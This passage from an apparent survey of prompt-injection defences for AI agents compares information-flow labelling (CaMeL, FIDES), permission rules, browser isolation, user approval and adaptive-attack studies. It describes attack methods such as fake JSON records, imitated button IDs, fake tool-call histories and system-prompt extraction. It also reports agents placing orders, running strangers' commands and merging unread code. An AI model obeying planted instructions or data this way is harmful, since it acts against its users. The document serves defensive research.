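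Some facts, such as who can currently open a shared file, are available only while the program runs. CaMeLoT could fully reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies for AgentDojo. When it can't determine in advance where a value came from, it treats the value as untrusted, which blocks some safe plans.

Nikolaou and colleagues ran both systems on AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, without attacks, using Claude Haiku 4.5. In 22 tasks, the plan didn't do what the user wanted under either system. The two systems agreed on 59 of the other 75 tasks. Under strict policies, both allowed the plan in 42 tasks and blocked it in 17, which is more than a fifth of the 75.

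### FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES, which labels each value with the people who could have influenced it and the people who may read it. When the agent combines two values *x* and *y*, the labels combine as follows:

- writers(*xy*) = writers(*x*) ∪ writers(*y*)
- readers(*xy*) = readers(*x*) ∩ readers(*y*)

For instance, if Ann, Ben and Carla may read one document and Ben, Carla and Dev may read another, only Ben and Carla may read a summary of both.

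Two policies use these labels. The first allows a tool call with serious consequences only if no untrusted data influenced it. The second allows a call that sends information only if every recipient is allowed to read that information. An injection can still trigger a message under the second policy, but the message can't reveal anything to people who aren't allowed to read it.

Nobody can tell exactly which parts of the context influenced a model's decision, so the program has to assume that all of them did. After the agent reads one untrusted email, every later decision counts as untrusted. FIDES avoids this by putting a value in an opaque variable whenever showing it to the model would make the context's label more restrictive. The model can still read everything else, such as the date and amount of a bank transaction whose description came from a stranger. The policy for sending messages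 can then require a trusted recipient and a trusted decision to send, while allowing untrusted text in the body.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, with and without the policies. The table shows the utility in each environment when there were no attacks, and the total number of successful attacks in a separate test.

| Agent | Office suite | Travel | Banking | Slack | Successful attacks |
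|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 152 |
| Ordinary agent with policies | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 0 |
| FIDES without policies | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% | 21 |
| FIDES with policies | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 0 |

The policies stopped the attacks even in an ordinary agent, but made it much less useful. FIDES recovered some of that usefulness on all but the travel tasks, where GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. Some of the remaining loss is deliberate, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policies are meant to prevent.

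The zeros depend on good labels. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack used it, but a developer would have to predict which fields an attacker might use. The zeros also mean only that no attack broke the policies. The researchers left out some attacks that AgentDojo had counted as successful, including ones that did only what the policies allowed, such as sending Slack messages without links.

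In one task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent couldn't see the descriptions, decided that a large payment was suspicious, and changed the password. This broke no policy, because the amounts and dates were trusted. Labels also don't cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. If an agent books a clinic appointment only when a test result is positive, the booking reveals the result even though no message contains it.

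### Permissions and sandboxes

Many agents have simpler controls. *Agentao* (2026) describes a permission system that checks each proposed tool call and its arguments, then allows the call, denies it or asks the user. The rules come in layers, from absolute prohibitions through restrictions for the current task to each tool's default setting. This layering keeps a broad permission from overriding a narrower restriction.

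Permission to use a tool is often too coarse. *ToolFence* (2026) gives the example of a tool that sends money. An agent with permission to use it can still enter any recipient. ToolFence therefore sets separate limits on sensitive arguments. Before the agent reads anything untrusted, a model writes these limits using only the user's request and the reviewed tool definitions. A stranger's email therefore can't influence the limits, though the model may still misunderstand the request.

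A rule that lets an agent email only the user's coworkers without approval can still be too loose. It may keep confidential documents inside the company, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a hijacked agent could ask a coworker to approve a sensitive action or ignore a security alert.

A sandbox restricts the environment the agent's tools run in, for example by cutting off files and network connections that the task doesn't need. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also recommend narrower tools. The Unix `find` command can run programs on the files it finds, so they would give the agent a tool that can only search. A sandbox doesn't protect data that the agent needs for its work, so a deceived agent analysing a salary database can still put the wrong salaries in a chart. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, because developers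 have to configure it for each new capability.

### Isolation in browser agents

Browser agents are especially hard to confine because the user's browser may be logged in to a bank, an email account and several social networks. Browsers keep these sites apart with the same-origin policy, which generally stops one site's code from reading another site's data. An agent that reads several sites bypasses this protection by bringing their contents together in one context.

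In January 2026, the security company Trail of Bits demonstrated the consequences in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities*. It tested several browsers, which it did not name because their makers declined to coordinate the disclosure. In one attack, planted text made the agent collect private data from a site where the user was logged in and send it to the attacker. This worked because the agent's requests automatically included the user's login cookies. In another, a malicious page got the agent to log the user in to an account the attacker controlled, where the user might later enter private information.

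The company's short-term advice is to run the agent's tools in a separate browser without the user's logins. This also removes much of the convenience, although users could log in again there for particular tasks. In the longer term, Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents. The browser would list every site and file whose content had entered the agent's context:

- With nothing on the list, the agent could send requests to any site.
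- With one site on the list, it could send requests only to that site.
- With two or more, it could send none, because nobody could tell which of them had influenced the model.

Code can enforce this rule without judging whether any text is hostile. But an agent that had compared keyboards at two shops could not buy one from either. The rule also would not stop attacks within a single site. By sending an Instagram user a direct message, Trail of Bits got the agent to retrieve the names of the user's contacts. If the agent can use Instagram's chat, it can send the names back without contacting another site.

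Google chose a more permissive design for Chrome, described in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025). An agent may need to collect ingredients from a recipe site and put them in a shopping cart on another site, so each task has one list of sites that the agent may read and another of sites where it may also click and type. If a page contains an advert from a site on neither list, the model doesn't see the advert.

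A model that has no access to web content decides which sites are relevant to the task, so the lists depend on its judgement. Fixed rules cover some of the worst cases. The agent can't open a web address it has made up, because the address might contain private data, and it must ask the user before visiting certain sensitive sites, such as banking sites. When Parker described the design in December 2025, Chrome had implemented only the list of sites where the agent may act.

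### Asking the user

Chrome's agent is also meant to ask the user before it makes a purchase or sends a message. This helps because only the user knows for certain what they wanted. But people who have to answer many such questions stop reading them.

Anthropic found that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approved 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests were probably harmless, so it also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each session, it replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers might have been more careful with their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for an automatic alternative. Even so, if people approve most clearly dangerous commands, they are unlikely to catch an attack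 designed to look normal.

Users paid more attention when they had more to judge, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed compared with 3% of individual requests. Asking users to approve a plan once may therefore work better than asking them to approve every step, though a plan doesn't show the values the agent will fill in later.

How precisely the monitor records an approval also matters. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply, but the monitor records only that the agent may send one message. An injection can make the agent use that permission to send private data before it sends the reply. If the monitor instead records the exact message, the agent can send nothing else. An attacker who can see exactly when messages arrive might still learn whether a secret matches the approved text, but this leaks much less.

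Anthropic's alternative to constant approval is a classifier, a model that reviews each tool call. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same experiment. In separate tests, it missed 12% of attacks from Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, at first and 7% after improvements. The classifier did far better than the testers, but it is also a model, so an attacker can try to fool it. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

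### Combining limits with typed values

Policies are easier to write when tools have typed arguments. If a payment tool has separate fields for the payee and the amount, a developer can limit payments to $100 and to payees on the user's list. The command line accepts a single string that can do almost anything. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands without approval. Many of these rules, such as one permitting any Python program, effectively allowed everything.

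A policy can also use types to limit how much untrusted data it allows. FIDES can add a value's type to its label, so the policy can distinguish an untrusted yes or no from an untrusted string. The policy could then allow the yes or no in the earlier task of checking emails for a meeting request. A developer who accepted only trusted data would have to forbid that task.

Labels, in turn, make up for a weakness of typed values. Suppose a quarantined model reads an invoice and returns the account number and the amount as integers. The schema accepts a false account number because it is still an integer. With labels, a policy can require the account number to come from the user's list of payees and allow the amount to come from the invoice, up to a $100 limit. An attacker could no longer redirect the payment, but a supplier on the list could still overcharge within the limit.

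## Does trained resistance hold against attackers who adapt?

Models trained to resist prompt injection have achieved their lowest attack success rates mostly in tests with fixed attacks, but a real attacker who fails once can try something else. If training alone made models reliable enough, few developers would need schemas, labels and permission rules, which take work to build and most of which also keep an agent from completing some ordinary tasks.

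### Why fixed attacks overstate safety

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a static benchmark measures whether a defence recognises known injections, not whether the agent would keep to the user's task if the attacker reworded them. Most defences judge untrusted text by its features, which an attacker can change while keeping the same goal.

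Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Attacker Moves Second* that a narrow set of examples does more harm in security than elsewhere in machine learning. A speech recogniser that has learned only a few accents still works for people with those accents, but an attacker will look for whatever the training missed. Researchers published many defences to protect image classifiers from doctored pictures, and others regularly broke those defences with variants of simple, known attacks. Nasr and colleagues therefore make the usual assumption in computer security that the attacker knows how the defence works and has plenty of computing power.

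A benchmark's choice of attacker goals can also make a model look safer than it is. Most benchmarks use a plainly malicious goal, such as sending money to a stranger. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) argue that a model may refuse such a goal because it knows about security, even if it hasn't learned to ignore instructions in data. GPT-5's results in *Meta-SecAlign* fit this explanation.

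### Twelve defences in 2025

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations reported attacks on 12 published defences. Some defended against prompt injection and others against jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its developer's rules. The researchers gave the attackers a lot of computing power because they wanted to find out whether anyone could break each defence, not how much computing that would take.

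Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching are defences that work only through the prompt. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Trained models did no better. Adaptive attacks raised the attack success rate against Meta-SecAlign from 2% to 96%, and an adaptive attack on StruQ made the model print the attacker's phrase in every case. PIGuard did best of four filters that scan text for injections, but attacks still succeeded against it 71% of the time.

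Nasr and colleagues also held a public competition with more than 500 participants, who found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting alone. The automated attack succeeded in 69% of a selected set of scenarios, while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them. Automated adaptive tests can therefore overstate safety too.

One working attack refutes a claim of near-perfect resistance, but it doesn't show how many criminals would have the resources to find it. Better training might also help. StruQ and Meta-SecAlign were trained on examples prepared in advance. Nasr and colleagues note that training gave image classifiers meaningful resistance only when the attacks adapted during the training. OpenAI has since applied this idea to language models with GPT-Red, which Kurakin and colleagues describe as training an attacking model and using it to make the defending model more robust.

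### Longer campaigns and smaller models

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested nine configurations in April 2026. The attacker, acting as a user, tried to extract three secrets from the system prompt, so the study bears only indirectly on planted text. None of the configurations used special training. The study is mainly useful for showing the effect of persistence. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with its safety filters off, served as both attacker and target, and the attacker made ten attempts per round.

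After 25 rounds, only the undefended version had revealed all three secrets. Deep and colleagues then continued for up to 500 rounds. All five defences that relied on a model, each tested on its own, failed between rounds 39 and 277, or after roughly 390 to 2,770 attempts. They describe the breakthroughs as abrupt, following long periods in which the attacker got almost nothing, so a short test would have given little warning.

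One filter, written in ordinary code, blocked any reply containing text from the system prompt. It allowed no leaks in three runs of 5,000 attempts each. Deep and colleagues conclude that developers should enforce security in code, as the NCSC also advises. But this experiment only weakly supports that advice, because the test detected leaks by searching for much the same text that the filter blocked. An altered secret could have passed the filter without counting as a leak.

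The researchers also tested all the defences together without that filter. In 5,000 attempts, the attacker got only fragments of the prompt and none of the secrets, so defences that failed separately lasted much longer in combination. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, whose testing tools the paper recommends.

In June 2026, He and colleagues reported tests of seven defences on AgentDojo with two small open models. For each defence, they compared the most successful fixed attack with the most successful of six adaptive attacks. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate across defences rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, it rose by 11.5 percentage points. However, the fixed attacks covered 420 cases and the adaptive ones only 40, which the researchers chose from cases where the model was vulnerable. Some of the increase may therefore come from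 the choice of cases.

He et al. developed their own defence, RETA, which trains a model to check at each step whether its next action follows from the user's request. Another model generates the training attacks and is rewarded for both their variety and their success. Every adaptive attack on RETA succeeded less than 10% of the time, with average success rates of 2.92% and 3.75% on the two models tested.

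RETA's results are evidence that better training can help models resist some adaptive attacks. But RETA's designers also chose the attacks, and other attackers might do better. Against Meta-SecAlign, for instance, their attacks succeeded at most 50% of the time, while Nasr and colleagues' attacks succeeded 96% of the time, though the two teams used different base models.

### Gemini 4 and a team of attacking agents

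In November 2026, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the largest of these tests on current models. They created 100 scenarios in which an agent works on a task, such as booking a tutoring session, and reads an injection in the last tool output. The attacker tries to make the agent perform a harmless but unrelated tool call, such as recording the user's blood pressure. An attempt counts as a success only if the agent calls the tool the attacker intended, with almost exactly the intended values.

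Sixteen attacking agents worked on each scenario and shared notes. Each could test 20 injections, for a total of up to 320 per scenario. The table gives the share of scenarios in which no attempt succeeded, first when each model attacked itself and then when the attacker was Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest one.

| Target model | Attacked by itself, 150 attempts | Attacked by Gemini 4 Argon, 150 attempts | Attacked by Gemini 4 Argon, 320 attempts |
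|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 82% | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 87% | 66% |

Gemini 4 Argon was the most resistant model, but the attackers broke 13 of its 100 scenarios within 150 attempts and 34 within 320. Three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, each resisted the attacks in 1% of scenarios at the full budget.

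The results show rapid progress in defence. Against the same attacker, given 150 attempts, resistance rose from 3% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 87% for Gemini 4 Argon. In the main tests, which hid the target's reasoning from the attackers, no weaker attacker broke more than 4% of Gemini 4 Argon's scenarios within 150 attempts. When attackers could see the reasoning, Gemini 3.8 Flash broke 8%. But an unchanged model becomes easier to attack as other models improve. Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted its own attacks in 82% of scenarios and Gemini 4 Argon's in 31%. A company that keeps an older model in service can't rely on the resistance measured when that model was released.

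Some of the conditions favoured the attackers. Google had turned off the defences it normally runs outside the model, and the attackers received a score after each attempt, with partial credit for coming close. A stranger sending emails would rarely get feedback this precise. In a smaller test on AgentDojo, the researchers left the outside defences on and used GLM-5.3 to attack Gemini 3.6 Flash. The attacks succeeded in only 6 of 80 scenarios, but this may be partly because they were limited to 25 attempts per scenario.

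The main tests also favoured the defenders because attackers couldn't add what they learned in one scenario to their list of strategies for the next. That list started with strategies that had worked on an older Gemini model. When Kurakin and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon attack Gemini 3.8 Flash with a list that started empty but could grow between scenarios, resistance was 5%, compared with 35% when the list stayed empty. They tested this only on Gemini 3.8 Flash, but Gemini 4 Argon might also do worse against attackers who learn between scenarios.

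### Figures from developers' system cards

Developers publish some of their own results in system cards, the reports on abilities and safety that accompany new models. According to Kurakin and colleagues, attacks from a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. However, people wrote those attacks against other models, so a new model faces a fixed set of attacks rather than ones adapted to it. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 reports that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark.

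Digital Applied (2026) gives the card's figure for adaptive attacks on coding agents as 0.41% for Fable 5, down from 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario. The 0.41% could be the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, which would mean that an attacker with 200 attempts almost always failed, or the share of all attempts that succeeded, which would mean an average of 0.82 successes per scenario.

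OpenAI's results show that its models resist prompt injection less well when it arrives in tool outputs than when users type it. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's October figures for GPT-6 Sol as 99.99% robustness to direct injection and 97.13% to indirect injection. The failure rates are therefore 0.01% and 2.87%, so the model failed 287 times as often on the kind of attack that matters most for agents. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes the same pattern in the previous generation. Both Anthropic and OpenAI released newer models in November.

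The setting can matter as much as the model. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 listed an attack success rate of zero over 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

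### The arithmetic of repetition

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the chances of another. The probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is then:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%, chance of succeeding at least once. With 300 attempts, the chance is 95%. Training that reduces the rate to 0.1% per attempt lowers the chance over 100 attempts to about 10%, but an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts again has a 63% chance. If GPT-6 Sol's failure rates applied to independent attempts, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 95% for indirect injection and 1% for direct injection.

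Attempts are rarely independent, though. If each attempt against Claude Opus 4.6 with a graphical interface had an independent 17.8% chance of success, eight attempts would give a 79% chance of at least one success. In Anthropic's test, reaching 79% took about 200 attempts, probably because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Attacks succeed early in the easy scenarios, so most later attempts go into the hard ones. In an extreme case, if an agent always followed an injection in one situation out of 100 and never in the other 99, the average success rate would be 1%, but 100 attempts in a randomly chosen situation would still succeed only 1% of the time.

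Learning has the opposite effect. The attackers targeting Gemini 4 Argon broke 13 of the 100 scenarios in the first 150 attempts, then 21 of the remaining 87 in the next 170. Their success rate per attempt was about 75% higher in the second period, even though they had already broken the easiest scenarios. The formula would have underestimated these attackers and greatly overestimated those in Anthropic's test. To measure the risk from 300 attempts, a developer has to test 300 attempts by an attacker who can learn from them.

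### How many attempts real attackers get

An attacker may get only a few attempts against one person's email agent. Each attempt requires another message, and three hundred strange emails from one sender would probably attract attention. The attacker may also never find out why an attempt failed, and failed tool calls can show up in the logs that David C recommends keeping.

But attackers can practise elsewhere. Anyone who subscribes to a commercial agent can test injections on their own account, and anyone with an open-weight model can test them on their own computer without the developer noticing. They can then send the victim only the version that worked. The low resistance of open-weight models matters for the same reason, since a company that builds an agent on one can't monitor or limit an attacker's practice.

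An injection that works on the attacker's practice account may fail against the victim, whose agent may have a different system prompt, different tools, other emails in its context or an extra filter. A developer who watches for repeated injections can also close the practice account. The adaptive tests give the attacker feedback from the same agent and task being attacked, so their results are closer to an upper limit on the attacker's success against one unknown target. They are more realistic for a widely used product with standard settings.

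When an attacker sends one successful injection to many people, the copies aren't independent attempts, because an injection that exploits a weakness in the model may work on most of its users or on almost none. An average success rate of 1% could therefore mean a few victims every day or, occasionally, a large number in one day.

### Higher costs for attackers

Supporters of training can reply that it doesn't have to stop every attack. If attackers need a frontier model and hundreds of attempts where a copied template used to work, many will give up or choose another target. The evidence for this is good. Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on the web came from a few templates, and weaker attackers rarely succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon. Even Nasr and colleagues, who broke all the filters they tested, consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

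Making injections more expensive to find protects some targets better than others. Suppose finding a working injection costs $10,000 and each successful use brings in $500. An attacker would lose money by targeting one ordinary user. But if the attacker can send the injection to 10,000 agents and it works on 1% of them, the 100 successes bring in $50,000. A single company with valuable secrets might also be worth the $10,000. Developers can reduce the attacker's return by finding injections quickly and training or filtering against them, but this doesn't protect the first victims.

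The effort an attack takes also depends on progress in AI. General improvements that help a model resist injections may also make it better at writing them. Kurakin and colleagues found that Gemini 4 Argon, the best attacker, also scored highest on a separate test of finding and exploiting software flaws. They conclude that developers should combine training with other defences.

### What would settle the question

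No experiment can prove that a trained model will resist every injection. As Nasr and colleagues put it, a test can only fail to show that the defence is broken. If *n* independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. After 200 failed attempts, that limit is 1.5%. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about three million failed attempts in a row, and the result would apply only to attackers like the ones used in the test.

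Testers could answer this question well enough by measuring the share of scenarios broken after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 attempts. The attackers would be independent, include both people and the strongest available models, know how the defence works, and be able to apply what they learned in one scenario to the next. Testers would include both harmless and harmful attack goals and check that the agent still completed ordinary tasks. If the share levelled off near zero and stayed there when the next generation of models attacked, training alone would be enough for many uses. In Kurakin and colleagues' test, the number of broken scenarios was still rising quickly at 320 attempts.

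The same attackers could then try an agent with a typed handoff, on the same tasks and with the same budget. That would show how much protection the handoff adds to the best training, and whether the added protection justifies the loss of utility. Jacob and colleagues used only one fixed injection per agent, so their experiments can't show this.

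## Does structure hold when a language model reads it?

Most tests of trained resistance measure whether a model obeys planted commands, not whether it is misled by data injection, such as a false sender name in an email. A structured format puts the sender and the body in separate fields, but how well this defends against data injection depends on whether code or a language model reads the fields.

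### Enforced and displayed structure

Suppose an email service returns the lunch email as JSON, with one field for the sender's address and another for the body. A program reads the address with a parser, which finds the boundaries between fields by exact rules. The body may contain punctuation that JSON uses for boundaries, but the software that wrote the JSON has escaped those characters, which marks them as ordinary text. The parser therefore returns the address that the email service recorded, whatever the sender typed in the body.

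If the program instead puts the JSON into a model's context and asks who sent the message, the model predicts an answer from all the tokens in its context. Text in the body that resembles a second message with its own sender can therefore change the answer, even though it would not affect a parser.

When a program parses structured data, code enforces the structure, but a language model only sees that structure as part of its input. A schema check doesn't solve this problem. Code can confirm that a message has exactly one sender, but a model reading the same message may still find two and act on that reading.

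*ChatInject* describes similar confusion elsewhere in the context, where attacks imitate the markers of chat roles so that a model gives planted text the authority of a role it doesn't have. *Data-Structure Injection (DSI) in AI Agents*, a 2025 report from the security company Zenity Labs, warns that structured text in an agent's input can also steer its tool calls, and advises developers to check those calls against a strict schema.

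### Tests on six models

Choi and colleagues measured how often models misread such boundaries. Their benchmark has 157 cases, 112 with JSON and 45 with web pages. The JSON cases cover calendar events, cloud files, emails, paper reviews, and GitHub issues and comments. Most of the JSON came from real services. Some questions asked for one fact, such as who wrote the first comment, and others concerned the whole response, such as how many events it listed. An attack succeeded if the model returned the attacker's data.

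The web cases copy the way many browser agents work. The agent's program turns a page into a list of buttons, links and passages of text, each with an ID number. The model picks a number, and the program clicks the matching element. The attacker's text imitated a button's entry in the list and reused a real button's ID number.

The table shows attack success without a defence and with two defences that the researchers tried.

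| Model | JSON, undefended | JSON, unpredictable names | JSON, characters removed | Web, undefended | Web, unpredictable IDs | Web, characters removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 3.0% | 3.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 33.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 3.0% | 1.5% | 60.0% | 0.0% | 26.7% |
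| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 33.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 0.0% | 3.0% | 93.3% | 0.0% | 18.3% |

The undefended web figures are all multiples of one fifteenth, so they may come from only 15 attacks per model. If so, 93.3% and 100% differ by one attack. But the difference between 33.3% and 100% is too large to be chance, and suggests that some training already makes models better at reading boundaries.

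An attacker doesn't have to copy the format exactly. Choi and colleagues attacked GPT-5.2 with false records whose punctuation a parser would never accept as a boundary. On JSON, these attacks succeeded 35.8% to 43.3% of the time, depending on the punctuation used. On web pages, inexact imitations succeeded less often than exact ones, but still in 20.0% to 53.3% of cases.

The overall shape of the planted text mattered more. Across the six models, complete false records succeeded in 31.3% to 43.3% of the JSON cases, compared with 11.8% to 20.0% for loose false fields that didn't form a valid record. The models seem to respond to how closely a passage resembles a record, whereas a parser relies on particular characters.

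### Removing characters and changing names

Programmers have long protected parsers by removing or escaping special characters in untrusted input, which works because a parser reacts to a short, known list of characters. A language model reacts to many more, so Choi and colleagues had to strip a wide range of punctuation from the untrusted fields. Attack success fell to 3.0% or less on JSON, but attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 still succeeded in 26.7% of the web cases.

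The filter also removed information the models needed. Web addresses and file paths are full of punctuation, and a model can't report a path correctly once a filter has removed parts of it. Without an attack, the models answered 81.2% to 84.8% of the JSON questions correctly before the filter and 67.9% to 72.3% with it. On web pages, utility fell from at least 97.8% to between 67.2% and 80.6%.

The other defence leaves the untrusted text alone and changes the structure around it. For each JSON response, the program adds a random six-character code to the field names and tells the model to trust only fields with that code. On web pages, it replaces the ID numbers with random codes. An attacker who posts a review today can't know which code the program will choose when an agent reads the review tomorrow. Hines and colleagues recommended random marks in spotlighting for the same reason.

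This reduced attack success to 3.0% or less on JSON and to zero on web pages. On JSON, utility fell by less than one percentage point for the OpenAI and Google models, by 5.3 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and by 7.1 points for Claude Opus 4.5. No model lost utility on web pages.

When the attacker knew the secret code, attacks on the web page version succeeded 60.0% to 100.0% of the time, while the success rate on the JSON version stayed at 3.0% or less. On a web page, the program provides part of the protection, because an invented ID doesn't match any button and the program has nothing to click. A correct ID removes that protection. In JSON, the model has to notice that a field's name lacks the code, so the structure is still only shown to the model and not enforced by the program, though it is harder to imitate. Documents without named fields, such as Markdown files, have nowhere to put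 the code.

### Attacks on working agents

Choi and colleagues also attacked commercial and open-source agents, including three that browse the web: Anthropic's Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and the open-source Nanobrowser. The user asked only for a summary of a page's reviews, but a planted review made the agent click a button the attacker had chosen. In Claude in Chrome, the click placed an order. The attack failed against OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which already used random element IDs.

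The coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI failed in two other situations. In one, the user asked the agent to apply the fix a project's maintainer had recommended in a GitHub discussion. A careful user might phrase the request this way because anyone can comment on the discussion. A stranger's comment contained what looked like a second comment, written by a maintainer, and the agent ran the stranger's command.

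In the other, the user asked the agent to review a proposed code change and merge it if it was good. The attacker had put a fake record of a tool call and its harmless result in the description of the change. The agent treated this as part of its own history, as evidence that it had already fetched the code. It approved the harmless version and merged the real one without reading it.

Requests for approval gave little protection. Claude in Chrome asked before it clicked, but didn't name the button. Claude Code described the stranger's command as the maintainer's suggestion, because the model had read it that way. People who already approve most of the dangerous commands they see, as Anthropic's testers did, would be even less likely to reject one that comes with a plausible but false explanation.

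### Defences in an agent benchmark

Choi and colleagues extended AgentDojo to compare defences. They used 96 of its user tasks and its 935 instruction injections, added 108 data injections, and tested agents based on GPT-5.2. With no defence beyond the model's own training, instruction injections succeeded 0.2% of the time and data injections 49.1%.

The comparison is uneven because AgentDojo's instruction injections are fixed and have been public since 2024, so developers have had time to train against attacks like them, while the data injections were new. Nasr and colleagues also showed that adaptive attacks can do much better than fixed ones. The two figures are good evidence that training against planted commands has done little to protect against planted data, but they don't show that data injection is harder to train against.

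The added defences kept instruction injection at or below 0.7%. Their results on data injection varied much more:

| Defence | Data injections that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 49.1% |
| Input filter | 50.0% |
| Check on the agent's actions by another model | 45.4% |
| Plan-then-execute | 40.7% |
| Unpredictable field names | 28.7% |
| Dual-model design | 25.0% |
| Data-flow tracking, normal setting | 23.1% |
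| Permission policies | 22.2% |
| Data-flow tracking, strict setting | 0.0% |

The input filter, Llama Prompt Guard 2, looks for text that resembles an injected command. It caught 326 of the 935 instruction injections but none of the 108 data injections, which contain no commands, only false data that looks ordinary, such as a false sender's name.

The action check in a system called LlamaFirewall tests whether each action fits the user's request. The actions did fit, because the agent was still doing what the user wanted, but with the wrong data. The check allowed 94 of the attacks and referred 14 to a person. It identified the planted data as the reason in only one of those 14 cases, so a reviewer would have looked for the wrong problem in the other 13.

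Plan-then-execute protects the list of actions, but data injection can work without changing that list. Choi and colleagues suspect that the small improvement occurred because the agent that ran the tools had a narrower job and so focused more on the expected form of the results.

Unpredictable names worked less well with agents than in the tests on isolated models. The attacks that still succeeded mostly added a false item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as a payment in a transaction history that the user wanted to total. The attacker only needed the model to include the extra payment in the total, and the model did so even though the payment's fields lacked the code.

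The dual-model design was CaMeL with its security policies switched off. The quarantined model misread the boundaries, as any model might, and returned the wrong value. The privileged model could not detect the error and used that value in its next tool call.

Permission policies from a system called Progent stopped an attack when a rule happened to limit the argument the attacker had changed. Choi and colleagues take the remaining 22.2% as a sign of how hard it is to write rules for every argument that matters.

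The figure for CaMeL's normal setting is partly due to a bug. When the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool output, the program failed to pass on the "untrusted" label, so the policies treated the value as safe. Choi and colleagues reported the bug to CaMeL's developers. Keeping labels at this step is also a problem for other systems. *APEX* (2026), a more recent proposal for checking agents' actions, points out that a label has to stay attached to the data when the model summarises or rephrases it.

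The strict setting also tracks indirect influence, such as when untrusted data decides whether a step takes place. It stopped all 108 attacks. Because ordinary code applies the policies, this result is stronger evidence of protection than the same result from a trained model would be, but it depends on the policies being complete. Choi and colleagues had to extend them to cover false data in the agent's final answer to the user.

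Strict tracking also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed to 36.5%, compared with 86.5% with no defense, 83.3% with unpredictable names and 81.4% with permission policies. With the bug fixed, the normal setting might stop most of the attacks and let the agent complete more tasks than strict tracking does, but we can't tell from Choi and colleagues' results.

### False claims that stay in their own field

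A model that read every field boundary correctly could still believe a claim that the writer of a field has no authority to make. *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) gives the example of a food delivery service that returns each restaurant's rating, which the service calculates, and descriptive tags, which the restaurant writes. A restaurant with a rating of 3.9 uses a tag to claim that the service has rated it 4.9. An agent looking for the highest-rated restaurant accepts the claim and orders there, although another restaurant has a genuine 4.5.

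The NVIDIA researchers tested such claims on two newer models. The attacker could change one component of a tool output, had ten attempts per case, and could see the agent's reasoning and the verdicts of any defence. Averaged over six groups of tasks, the attacks succeeded in 84.7% of cases against Gemma 4 31B IT and 21.6% against GPT-5.6 Luna.

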